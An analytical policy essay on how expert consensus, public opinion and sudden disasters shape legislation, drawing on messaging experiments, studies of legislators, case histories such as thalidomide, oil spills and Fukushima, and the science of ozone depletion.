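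On October 29, 2026, Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to revive the OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, joined him (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint about slow reports. But the bill specifies no funding, and Congress had about two months left to pass it. Takano's 2019 version had 51 cosponsors, and his two later versions had 31 and 11.

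The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to study the technology's effect on national security, is seeking sponsors for two more modest bills. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write the GAO team into law for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year. NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create the science adviser that NAPA recommended.

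A permanent legal footing would matter because the GAO team depends on the rest of the agency. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting the GAO's budget by 49 percent, and the agency's head warned that the cut would force it to curtail its work on science and technology. Congress kept the budget roughly level. In November 2026, President Trump chose Eric Ueland, the deputy head of the White House budget office, to lead the GAO for a 15-year term (Heckman, 2026, *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process*). The GAO has challenged the administration's spending decisions, so the choice raises doubts about the agency's independence. The first NSCEB bill would not remove those doubts, because the GAO's head would still run the technology team.

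### Procedure and advice

Congress has built the CBO's findings into its procedures, while the OTA could only offer advice. When a committee approves a bill, the law requires the CBO to estimate the bill's cost, whether or not the committee wants an estimate. The OTA began a study only if a committee chair, its board or its director wanted one, and members could ignore the result without breaking any rule. This difference helps explain why legislators who dislike the CBO's conclusions still negotiate over them.

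Two agencies are too few to show that the CBO survived because of procedure alone. The CBO also analyzes the federal budget, which nearly every bill affects, and committees need its help to write their own proposals. An office that studied nuclear waste or gene editing would have had fewer regular users in Congress, whatever the rules.

Most scientific findings would also be hard to use in the same role. A budget rule works because staff can express a bill's effects as one figure and compare it with a limit. An assessment of a new technology may conclude that it will help some people and expose others to a risk of uncertain size. Congress could require such an assessment before a vote, but it could not turn the result into a pass or a fail without first deciding how much risk to accept, which scientists cannot decide for it.

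The CBO reviews published research and consults outside specialists, so agreement among experts can affect its cost estimates, but only by changing what the CBO expects a program to cost the government. Even if every epidemiologist agreed that a program would save 10,000 lives, it would count the same under the budget rules as an equally expensive program that saved none.

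## The route through public opinion to votes

Expert agreement could also change the law through voters, who might learn that experts agree, come to support action, and then pressure their representatives or replace them. Most research on this route concerns climate change, where psychologists have spent years testing the message that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet.

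### What consensus messages change

The main theory behind such messages, the gateway belief model, predicts that people who learn how widely scientists agree will become more likely to believe that climate change is real and human-caused, and will worry about it more. These changes should then increase their support for action.

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans, who answered the same questions at the start and end of a survey. In between, most of them saw a consensus message. On average, their estimate of the share of scientists who agree rose from 67 to 80 percent. On scales from 0 to 100, belief that humans are the cause rose by 4 points, worry by 4.5 and support for action by 1.7.

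But people's answers can change between two rounds of questions even if they see no message. Kahan (2017), in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, reanalyzed the data and found that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in beliefs or support for action. In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied that the message did affect beliefs directly, and affected support indirectly through those beliefs.

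A larger experiment settled part of this dispute. In *The gateway belief model* (2019), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach showed the message to half of 6,301 Americans and gave the other half a word-sorting task. Worry rose by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale in the first group and by 0.18 in the second, so Kahan was right to insist on a control group. The differences between the groups were small but statistically clear on every measure. Support for action, for example, rose by 0.11 points with the message and 0.03 without it.

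Even this result is weak evidence of support for a law. The question was whether people should do more or less to reduce climate change, and someone can answer "much more" and still oppose a carbon tax.

The experiment also supports the first step of the model better than the later ones. The researchers randomly assigned the message, but they could not do the same for changes in belief or worry. If a person's worry and support both rose, the worry may have caused the support, or both may have risen because the survey made the person think about the subject. In the model's standardized estimates, the message raised perceived consensus by 0.40 and each unit of perceived consensus raised support by 0.10, so the resulting effect on support was only 0.04.

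Two other studies are broader. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Večkalov and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 76 experiments on climate messages of every kind. The table gives standardized effects, which divide the difference between two groups by the usual spread of the measure. An effect of 0.5 puts the average person in the message group above 69 percent of the control group, and an effect of 0.02 puts them above 51 percent.

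| Outcome | van der Linden and colleagues: consensus message, US | Večkalov and colleagues: consensus message, 27 countries | Rode and colleagues: all kinds of message, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.88 | 0.47 | – |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Worry or concern | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
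| Support for action or policy | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The effects in the first column look larger partly because they are measured against the spread of changes in each person's answers, which is smaller than the spread of the answers themselves. Measured against the spread of the answers, the effect on support would be about 0.05 instead of 0.09.

The messages changed people's perceptions of what scientists believe far more than their support for policies. Rode and colleagues suggest that it is harder to win support for policies because they cost money, and that many of the messages aimed only to change beliefs. They did not separately report the effect of consensus messages on policy support. Across all climate attitudes combined, consensus messages had an effect of 0.09, about the same as other messages.

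Večkalov and colleagues recruited volunteers online, about two-thirds of whom had a university degree. Before seeing any message, they already estimated that 85 percent of scientists agreed, so they had less to learn than the Americans in the earlier studies. Some participants saw a second version, which added that 88 percent of climate experts in a survey considered climate change a crisis, but it did not increase policy support any more than the first.

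Conservatives did not reject the message in either experiment. In the American one, they raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals did, but they started lower, at 62 percent compared with 76. Their own beliefs did not move more than liberals' did. People can learn that nearly all climate scientists agree and still distrust them. Some may also resent being told what to think. Rode (2022) discusses a study in which this resentment reduced policy support, but that study did not report whether the message reduced support overall.

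Results for single countries call for caution, because when researchers test many messages in many places, a few results will stand out by chance. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that in an earlier international study a consensus message raised policy support by 9 percent in Romania and lowered it by 5 percent in Canada. But Večkalov and colleagues found evidence against such differences between countries.

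In the most recent large test, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel and colleagues (2026) tried the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between the parties. The most successful message combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates, according to ScienceUpFirst's summary of the same title. But none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. Like donating, writing to a senator or abandoning a favorite candidate demands more of people than stating an opinion, so a change in stated support may overstate the pressure that legislators feel.

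### Scientists or party leaders?

Outside an experiment, people also hear from those who dispute the consensus. In 2002 the political strategist Frank Luntz advised keeping scientific uncertainty at the center of the climate debate, because the public would change its views if it thought scientists had settled the matter. The evidence suggests this was shrewd advice. In Rode and colleagues' meta-analysis, messages meant to create doubt had an effect of −0.29, more than three times the size of the effect of messages meant to reduce doubt. Experiments in *The gateway (mis)belief model* also found that misinformation lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement and weakened their own beliefs about the climate.

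People also get signals, called elite cues, from party leaders and other prominent figures. Carmichael and Brulle, in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, combined dozens of surveys to track American concern about climate change from 2001 to 2013, and compared its rises and falls with possible causes. Elite cues, campaigning by advocacy groups, the weather and the economy all appeared to affect concern. Media coverage did too, but it largely followed elite cues and the economy. The release of scientific information to the public had no effect.

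Such estimates are fragile because they rest on about fifty quarters of data and several causes that change together. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012), which covered 2002 to 2010, found that extreme weather had no effect on concern, but the later analysis found that it did. Climate scientists also broadly agreed throughout these years, so the data cannot show how the public would have reacted to divided scientists. The studies are better evidence against the narrower idea that publishing more science makes the public more concerned.

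Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, asked why Republican voters have grown more skeptical of climate science since the 1990s. They used nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 and an automated analysis of news coverage. The most consistent predictor of skepticism was the volume of cues from Democratic leaders. As these leaders spoke more in support of climate science, Republican voters became more doubtful, apparently because the message came from the opposing party.

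Merkley and Stecula also checked whether politicians were instead responding to voters. According to Big Think, changes in public opinion did not predict later changes in the number or direction of cues. An experiment on nearly 3,000 adults paired a statement of the scientific consensus with a cue from a Democrat or a Republican, and the results supported the view that leaders' cues can increase skepticism.

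The order of events does not prove cause. A climate bill, for instance, might lead Democrats to make speeches and conservative commentators to attack the science a few weeks later, and the attacks, not the speeches, might change Republican minds. But a comparison with evolution also points to political leaders. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news more were more skeptical of climate change, while following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. Disagreement among scientists cannot explain the contrast, because scientists agree on both subjects, but politicians argued far more about the climate.

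Parties can shape voters' opinions, which complicates any study of whether legislators follow voters. A senator who votes as most constituents wish may be following opinions that the senator's own party created. Experts also face a dilemma, because a party leader who promotes their findings can spread them widely but make the other party's voters less willing to accept them.

### What legislators think voters want

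If a message does change opinion in a district, the legislator still has to notice the change. One member of Congress whom Kingdon interviewed complained, "You're here to represent your people but you don't know what they want."

Surveys suggest that politicians often misjudge their constituents' opinions. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 politicians about opinion in their constituencies on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, state legislators of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans made the larger errors. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes found that senior congressional staff, whom members rely on to tell them what voters want, also misjudge constituents' opinions.

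The errors may not all favor conservatives. In a Niskanen Center interview about more recent work, Alexander Furnas describes finding that unelected officials, lobbyists and people in the media assume the public agrees with them more than it does. Either kind of error could hide a small change in opinion. A legislator who believes that 40 percent of the district supports a policy, when the true figure is 55, is unlikely to notice a rise to 57.

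In two field experiments, researchers gave state legislators polling data to try to correct such errors. Butler and Nickerson ran theirs in New Mexico in 2008, before a special session on the governor's plans for spending a budget surplus, including a one-time tax rebate. They surveyed 10,690 residents and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

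In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) offered 2,346 state legislators access to a website showing public opinion on major policies. Despite repeated invitations, only 11 percent looked at it in their first study and 2.3 percent in their second. Those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

Kalla's *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (2018) describes the first study, which covered eight issues, including abortion, background checks for gun buyers, the minimum wage and a requirement to generate some electricity from renewable sources. On the website, each legislator could see public opinion on four of the issues, chosen at random. Some saw figures for their own district, and others saw only regional figures, from which they could learn little about their own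 voters. Researchers later surveyed the legislators on all eight issues without mentioning the website.

| What legislators could see on the issue | Average error in judging district opinion | Share whose intended vote matched the district majority |
|---|---|---|
| District figures | 17.5 points | 81.4% |
| Regional figures | 15.8 points | 82.6% |
| No figures | 17.9 points | 81.5% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the study could have missed a moderate effect. Only 22 percent of the legislators who visited the website, roughly 60 people, answered the later survey. The margin of error is wide enough that the district figures could have reduced the average error by as much as 6 points, or about a third.

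### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments found different effects partly because they delivered the data differently. Butler and Nickerson sent it to legislators, while Kalla and Porter asked legislators to log in to see it. This explains why so few legislators saw the data in the second experiment, but not why the data didn't help those who did.

The issues also differed. A one-time rebate is an unfamiliar question on which few legislators have made promises. On abortion or guns, a legislator has probably taken a public position, knows what the party expects and has heard from organized groups for years, so a new poll adds little. Legislators who have already chosen a side may also have little use for accurate information about public opinion, since they could only learn from it that they are out of step.

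Timing probably also made the New Mexico data more useful, because legislators there were about to vote on the proposals in the survey. Legislators in the other experiment faced no particular vote and answered questions at least two weeks after the last invitation to use the website.

Legislators may have found the figures less convincing in the later experiment. Butler and Nickerson surveyed residents directly about the proposals, while Kalla and Porter estimated district opinion with a statistical model that combined a large national survey with information about each district. Such models work fairly well, but a legislator might trust years of conversations with voters more. Kalla and Porter then used the same estimates to judge whether legislators were right, so anyone who saw the figures and disbelieved them counted as mistaken.

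Finally, Butler and Nickerson measured votes, while Kalla and Porter measured perceptions and intended votes. Because the experiments differed in all these ways, they cannot show which difference mattered most. The type of issue seems the most likely explanation, because the briefings and expert summaries in other experiments also worked best where politicians had few commitments. If so, legislators are most willing to follow public opinion on questions that the public rarely thinks about.

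### Does opinion change votes on climate?

Kalla cites several studies finding that liberal voters tend to have representatives with liberal voting records, and conservative voters tend to have representatives with conservative ones. This pattern can arise in three ways. Voters may elect people who already agree with them, legislators may adjust to their voters, or voters may adopt the views of their party's leaders. Only the second would let a consensus message change a sitting senator's vote. The first could change who holds the seat, but that might take several elections, and a shift of a few points would not change the winner in a safe seat.

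Legislators in Kalla and Porter's first study misjudged the level of support by almost 18 points on average, but their intended votes already matched the district majority about 81 percent of the time. This is possible because a legislator can misjudge the size of a majority without mistaking which side it is on. Perfect knowledge of public opinion could therefore have changed at most about a fifth of these votes. The calculation left out districts with nearly even opinion, where a small change in opinion is most likely to create a new majority.

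Majority support for a policy can also fail to sway legislators if voters don't care much about the issue. Polls that Rode and colleagues cite show that 77 percent of people who voted for Donald Trump supported producing renewable energy on public land. In another poll, only 22 percent of Republicans thought that global warming should be a high priority for the president and Congress. The polls used different questions and samples, but together they suggest that a Republican legislator could vote against a popular energy bill at little risk, because few of the voters who liked the bill would choose a candidate because of it.

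Public support for a policy is different from the issue's salience, which is how much it affects people's votes. Consensus messages aim to raise support, but a legislator worried about reelection has more reason to watch the issues that decide how people vote.

### Multiplying the steps

A rough calculation shows how much of a message's effect on public opinion could reach legislators' votes. Suppose 20 senators are undecided on a climate bill, and a campaign spreads a consensus message in their states. The calculation starts with a 4-point rise in support among people who see the message, which is the top of the range that Voelkel and colleagues found for any attitude. All the other inputs are invented.

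| Step | Low salience | High salience | High salience and party conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in support among people who see the message | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Share of constituents who see it | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of the rise that lasts until the vote | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Share of the remaining rise that a senator notices | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Added chance of a yes vote for each point noticed | 1 point | 3 points | 3 points |
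| Total added chance of a yes vote | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 0.18 points |
| Average votes gained from 20 senators | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

In the low-salience column, the 4-point rise becomes 1 point across the state, because only a quarter of constituents see the message. Half of that fades before the vote, and the senator notices a fifth of what remains, or 0.1 points. The campaign gains one-fiftieth of a vote. In the earlier Senate example, the briefing gained a whole vote by making each of 20 undecided senators 5 points more likely to vote yes.

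High salience increases the gain ninefold, because senators notice more of the change and respond more strongly to it. But attention can also lead party leaders to get involved. In the last column, most of the people the message had won over change back in response to the leaders' cues, which removes four-fifths of the gain.

If the message reached everyone and its effect never faded, the gain in the low-salience column would be eight times as large, but still only 0.16 votes. A sustained campaign might achieve more than a single message. Večkalov and colleagues note that other studies still detected the effect on perceived consensus days or weeks later, but they expect each repetition to add less than the one before.

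Multiplication is also valid only if senators respond proportionally to every change in opinion. A senator might ignore a rise from 44 to 45 percent but pay close attention to one from 49 to 51, so the same campaign could influence senators in only a few states.

The calculation treats salience as fixed, but a message could raise it by making people care more about the issue. The gateway experiments provide only weak evidence for this, because they found small increases in worry and did not measure whether anyone would vote differently because of the climate.

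## Sudden events compared with accumulated evidence

Consensus messages change public opinion slowly and slightly, while a disaster can make an issue salient overnight. Many political scientists think that stalled proposals often become law after disasters, and that experts have the most influence when they already have a proposal ready.

### Windows and bursts

John Kingdon interviewed House members about their votes in 1969 and later interviewed people who worked on health and transportation policy. In a 1984 book he described policymaking as three mostly independent streams. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues explain in *During Disaster* (2021) that the problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention, and the policy stream contains proposed solutions. The politics stream contains party control, interest groups' preferences and what officials think the public wants. A proposal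 has its best chance during a policy window, a short period when its supporters can bring all three together.

Experts contribute to two of these streams by helping to develop solutions and by producing indicators, the statistics that show a problem getting worse. Kingdon thought that indicators often need something more vivid to get policymakers' attention, such as a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience.

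Solutions may have to be ready before a sudden event draws attention to a problem, because attention often moves elsewhere before anyone can work out a response from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016). Opportunities for policy change are common, but most pass before anyone uses them.

Baumgartner and Jones reached a similar conclusion by studying how policies change over long periods. Their punctuated-equilibrium theory holds that most policies stay nearly the same for years and then change a great deal in a short time. In the quiet years, a small circle of officials, interest groups and specialists manages the issue and largely agrees on how to see it. When the issue attracts wider attention, outsiders bring criticisms, and the circle can lose control. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, however, Jones and Baumgartner attribute most of this pattern to institutional friction, meaning the rules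 and procedures, such as veto points, that make it hard to turn public priorities into policy.

Friction can make slow influences look unimportant. Suppose a bill needs 60 votes and starts with 40. Growing evidence adds one vote a year, and a disaster would add eight votes for one year only. If the disaster came in year 5, the bill would fail with 53 votes. If it came in year 15, the bill would pass with 63. Most people would then credit the disaster, although the evidence supplied 15 of the 23 new votes and would have passed the bill by itself five years later.

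### Which events focus attention

Kingdon's idea of a focusing event was broad enough to include the spread of a symbol. In 1997, the political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed it so that researchers could measure it. He defined a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or suggests that greater harm could follow, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 does not qualify, because experts had long expected a pandemic and the disease spread everywhere over months.

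Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquake scientists and engineers were organized and pressed Congress to reduce future damage. No comparable group did this for hurricanes, and the debate after a hurricane was mostly about relief.

Birkland has since become more cautious. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he calls his original theory "rather mechanistic" and says that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but do not create new policies by themselves. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event seldom opens a window for policy change, and that windows open as experience with a problem builds up. If so, disasters are also a kind of accumulated evidence. Sudden events and accumulated evidence can also coincide, as when scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole.

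### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Since 1938, American drug companies had needed to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, began hearings on the industry in 1959, mainly because he thought drugs cost too much. His 1961 bill would have required companies to prove that new drugs worked and to license their patents to competitors after a few years. Few colleagues were interested, and by the summer of 1962 a Senate committee had removed much of the bill's substance.

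The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of its safety. But the company had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for what it called trials. About 20,000 patients took them, including at least 207 pregnant women, and officials linked the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the country.

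To revive his bill, Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962. Both chambers passed a stronger version unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

The law's most famous provision, proof of effectiveness, was in Kefauver's bill before the scandal. It would have done little about thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. In response to the scandal, the FDA drafted new rules giving it more control over drug trials, and Congress added a requirement that doctors normally get patients' consent before testing drugs on them. The scandal won votes for only part of Kefauver's bill. His patent proposal, which had been central to his plan for lower prices, did not become law.

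According to Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024), the effectiveness rule became a foundation for modern clinical trials, and government contractors spent the rest of the 1960s checking whether drugs approved since 1938 worked.

This is the classic example of a remedy that was ready when a sudden event made it possible to pass, but the remedy did not come from expert consensus. Senator Kefauver, who had a long-standing interest in monopolies, had taken up one side of a professional dispute. Pharmacologists had told his subcommittee that many drugs on the market were useless. The American Medical Association opposed the effectiveness rule, arguing that doctors should judge for themselves whether a drug worked.

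It is also hard to know what would have happened without the thalidomide disaster. The Kennedy administration already supported some changes to drug law, so Congress might have passed a weaker bill anyway.

### Two oil spills

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been working on a general oil-spill law for about a decade, according to *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (Mulkern 2010). The effort had stalled over whether federal rules should override state rules.

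That argument continued after the spill. Members also disagreed about how quickly tankers should have double hulls and how much oil companies should pay for damage. President George H. W. Bush threatened to veto any bill without a limit on liability. The final compromise left state laws in force, gave smaller ships longer to add a second hull and capped damages at $75 million. The House had passed its version by 375 to 5, and both chambers approved the compromise unanimously. Bush signed it as the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, about 17 months after the spill.

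In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and released about 168 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, 15 times as much as the Exxon Valdez had spilled. The House passed extensive changes to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but the Senate did not. A note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, *Oil Pollution Act* (2011), described the amendments that Congress did enact as very limited. A 2012 law sent most of the civil penalties for the spill to the Gulf states, but Congress did not overhaul the rules on spills or liability. Isacks therefore slightly overstates the case in *Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later* by writing that Congress did not act.

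The people Mulkern interviewed offered many reasons for the difference. In 1990 both parties had more moderates, and Bush wanted an environmental record to run on. Pictures of oil on an Alaskan wilderness were more shocking than those from the Gulf, and many people in the Gulf depended on drilling for work. Oil was more expensive in 2010, and an election was months away. Most of these people were lobbyists or lawyers looking back 20 years, and two cases are too few to tell which reasons mattered.

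The two cases rule out a simple relationship between the size of a disaster and the size of the response. In 2010 the House had passed a remedy, so the lack of a drafted one was not the main problem. The Senate's leading bill would have removed the $75 million cap, and Republicans and some Democrats from oil states objected that only the largest companies could then afford to drill. Senators disagreed about who should pay for the harm that oil does, and more scientific agreement about that harm would not have settled the question.

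### Germany after Fukushima

In the fall of 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition extended the operating lives of Germany's nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years, delaying a phase-out that Social Democrats and Greens had enacted in 2002. The following March, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within days, Merkel's government ordered Germany's seven oldest reactors offline. On June 30, 2011, the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Many of those who voted for the closures had voted for the extension eight months earlier.

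German reactor specialists had changed their minds far less. The government's Reactor Safety Commission reviewed the plants that spring and judged them better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been, though it found weaknesses in some older ones. A separate ethics commission, whose members included church leaders and social scientists, recommended phasing out nuclear power within a decade. Merkel, who trained as a physicist, said the accident had changed her view because it happened in a country as technologically advanced as Japan.

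Politics had also changed. Nuclear power was unpopular in Germany long before 2011, and two weeks after the accident Merkel's party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost six decades, to a Green-led coalition. The accident gave her government a reason to abandon a policy that was losing it votes. As in the American drug case, a remedy was available, since parliament had enacted a phase-out nine years earlier. But the phase-out came from the anti-nuclear movement and the parties close to it, not from a consensus of reactor engineers.

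Birkland notes that countries drew different conclusions from Fukushima. France and Britain, for example, kept their nuclear programs. Governments had access to the same information about the accident, so their different responses must come largely from conditions at home.

### Natural disasters in 85 countries

Famous cases cannot show how often disasters lead to reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined 85 countries that had reported their progress under a United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk. Governments scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and preparedness. The researchers compared average scores for 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 to see whether countries that had suffered more or worse disasters in the first period improved more by the second.

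The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers counted disasters, deaths, people affected or economic losses. They compared each country's disasters with its own history, so a flood counted as severe only if it was unusual for that country. Changing the historical period from 10 to 40 years did not change the result.

Similar shocks could also precede very different responses. Chile and Japan both suffered losses several times their 30-year averages. Chile's score then rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest gain of any country, while Japan's did not change, even though its disasters included the 2011 tsunami.

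These results count against the idea that disasters regularly produce better policy, but they don't show that disasters never do. Officials scored their own countries' progress, and the scores measured policy in general, not new laws. The timing of the scores could also hide quick responses. If a country had an earthquake in 2007 and reformed its building rules in 2008, the reform would raise its score for the first period and make its later improvement look smaller.

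### Mass shootings and state gun laws

Mass shootings allow a closer test because researchers can count gun laws and see whether they tightened or loosened restrictions. For *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2019; published in a journal in 2020), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from the 50 states between 1990 and 2014. They used difference-in-differences to compare changes in gun legislation in states that had a mass shooting with changes in other states.

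A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the state the following year by about 15 percent, or 2.4 bills in an average state, although mass shootings caused only about 0.13 percent of gun deaths. By a rough estimate, each death in a mass shooting led to as many bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. Shootings that got more television coverage were followed by more bills, which suggests that attention explains much of the effect, though the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage.

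The effect of a mass shooting on gun laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. Under Republican control, a mass shooting led to a 115 percent increase in the number of laws passed that loosened gun restrictions. Under Democratic control, it had no statistically significant effect on the number of laws that loosened or tightened them. Across all states, the researchers also found no statistically significant effect on the number of laws that tightened restrictions.

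The finding about loosening is better supported than the finding of no effect on tightening, because the estimates for tightening were imprecise. Shootings that killed ten or more people did seem to lead to tighter laws under both parties, but that result rests on only 11 cases. This part of the study also covers only 37 percent of the laws. Two people judged each law's direction from a summary, and the researchers left out nearly half of the laws because the two disagreed and another 13 percent because both judged them neutral or unclear. The method also misses any reaction that spread across the whole country.

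Luca and colleagues suggest that each party responds to attention by acting on the issues it is known for. Supporters of gun rights were also better organized in these years, when groups favoring gun control had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. In UCLA Anderson Review, Poliquin says he expects that advocates of gun control will now be more likely to have specific proposals ready when a shooting makes news. The data end in 2014, too early to test his prediction.

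### Starting from the law or from the disaster

Histories of legislation tend to start with a law and trace it back to a cause, usually a disaster, which makes disasters look more powerful than they are. Suppose a country has 300 serious accidents in a decade and passes 20 safety laws, 15 of them after an accident. Accidents preceded 75 percent of the laws, but at most 5 percent of the accidents led to one.

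Even the 75 percent could be coincidence. Birkland looks for an event's effects over the following two years. If accidents of some kind happen at random about once a year, the chance of at least one in any two-year period is 1 − e⁻², or 86 percent, so about 86 percent of laws would follow an accident within two years even if accidents had no influence on Congress. A disaster that precedes a law is weaker evidence of influence when disasters of that type are common.

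### Does consensus supply the remedy and the event supply the votes?

A common way to reconcile these findings is to say that experts come to agree on a remedy over many years, and a disaster then leads enough legislators to vote for it. This explains why a proposal can fail repeatedly and then pass almost unopposed, and why some of the provisions that pass have little to do with the disaster.

The second half of the claim holds up better than the first. In the drug, tanker and nuclear cases, an event helped win votes for a proposal that already existed in draft or in an earlier law. But the drafts came from a senator, from years of bargaining in Congress and from a political movement. A measles outbreak preceded California's stricter vaccine law, a remedy on which doctors largely agreed, but an event can also help a proposal on which experts are divided. The successful proposals all had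 organized supporters who were ready to use the opportunity.

Sudden events don't reliably win votes for the proposal that experts prefer. After a shooting, a group that wants armed teachers and a group that wants background checks can both present a finished bill, and the majority party chooses between them. Expert agreement might influence that choice if legislators had no firm commitments, but it would probably matter much less on an issue that already divides the parties.

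The claim also can't be used to predict which event will lead to a law, so it is little help to someone preparing for the next oil spill or a serious AI incident. Birkland accepts that researchers can judge an event's power only by watching what follows. If a law passes, they can say that the policy window was open, and if none does, they can say that it was closed or that nobody used it in time.

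Neither Nohrstedt and colleagues nor Luca and colleagues measured whether experts agreed on a remedy beforehand, so the statistical evidence does not test the claim directly. To do that, researchers would need to list the available proposals before any disaster and record how far experts agreed on each. They could then see whether a disaster raised the chances of the proposals with broad expert support more than those of the others.

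## Ozone depletion and acid rain

Researchers can compare the dates of scientific reports and political decisions on ozone depletion and acid rain to see how much experts agreed on by the time governments acted. Acid rain is a more direct test of the value of research, because Congress paid for ten years of studies that were supposed to inform a law.

### Ozone: what scientists knew at each decision

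In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it in a second reaction and can react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. But nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and an executive at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told senators that the hypothesis was "purely speculative."

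Congress amended the Clean Air Act anyway three years later, in 1977. The amendment, quoted in Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, so the agency did not have to prove harm first. In 1978 the EPA used a separate law on toxic chemicals to ban CFCs from most spray cans. The ban cost little because consumers had already cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half.

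The scientific case then seemed to weaken. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 percent. In 1982 American delegates to international talks said they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957. No model had predicted this, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or changing air currents had caused it. The following year, an international assessment led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone, but could not explain the Antarctic loss.

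The Montreal Protocol, adopted on September 16, 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. The negotiators had chosen not to consider the Antarctic ozone hole because its cause was unknown. That month, NASA aircraft flying into the hole from Chile measured low ozone where levels of a reactive form of chlorine were high. NASA announced the first results two weeks after the treaty was adopted.

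The Senate voted 83–0 to approve the treaty on March 14, 1988. The next day, the Ozone Trends Panel, a large group of scientists convened by NASA, announced that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The panel blamed CFCs for most of the Antarctic loss but was less sure what caused the wider decline, which explains why Grundmann says it reached no consensus on causes. Sunstein lists this panel among the assessments that paved the way for the Montreal negotiations, but it reported six months after they ended.

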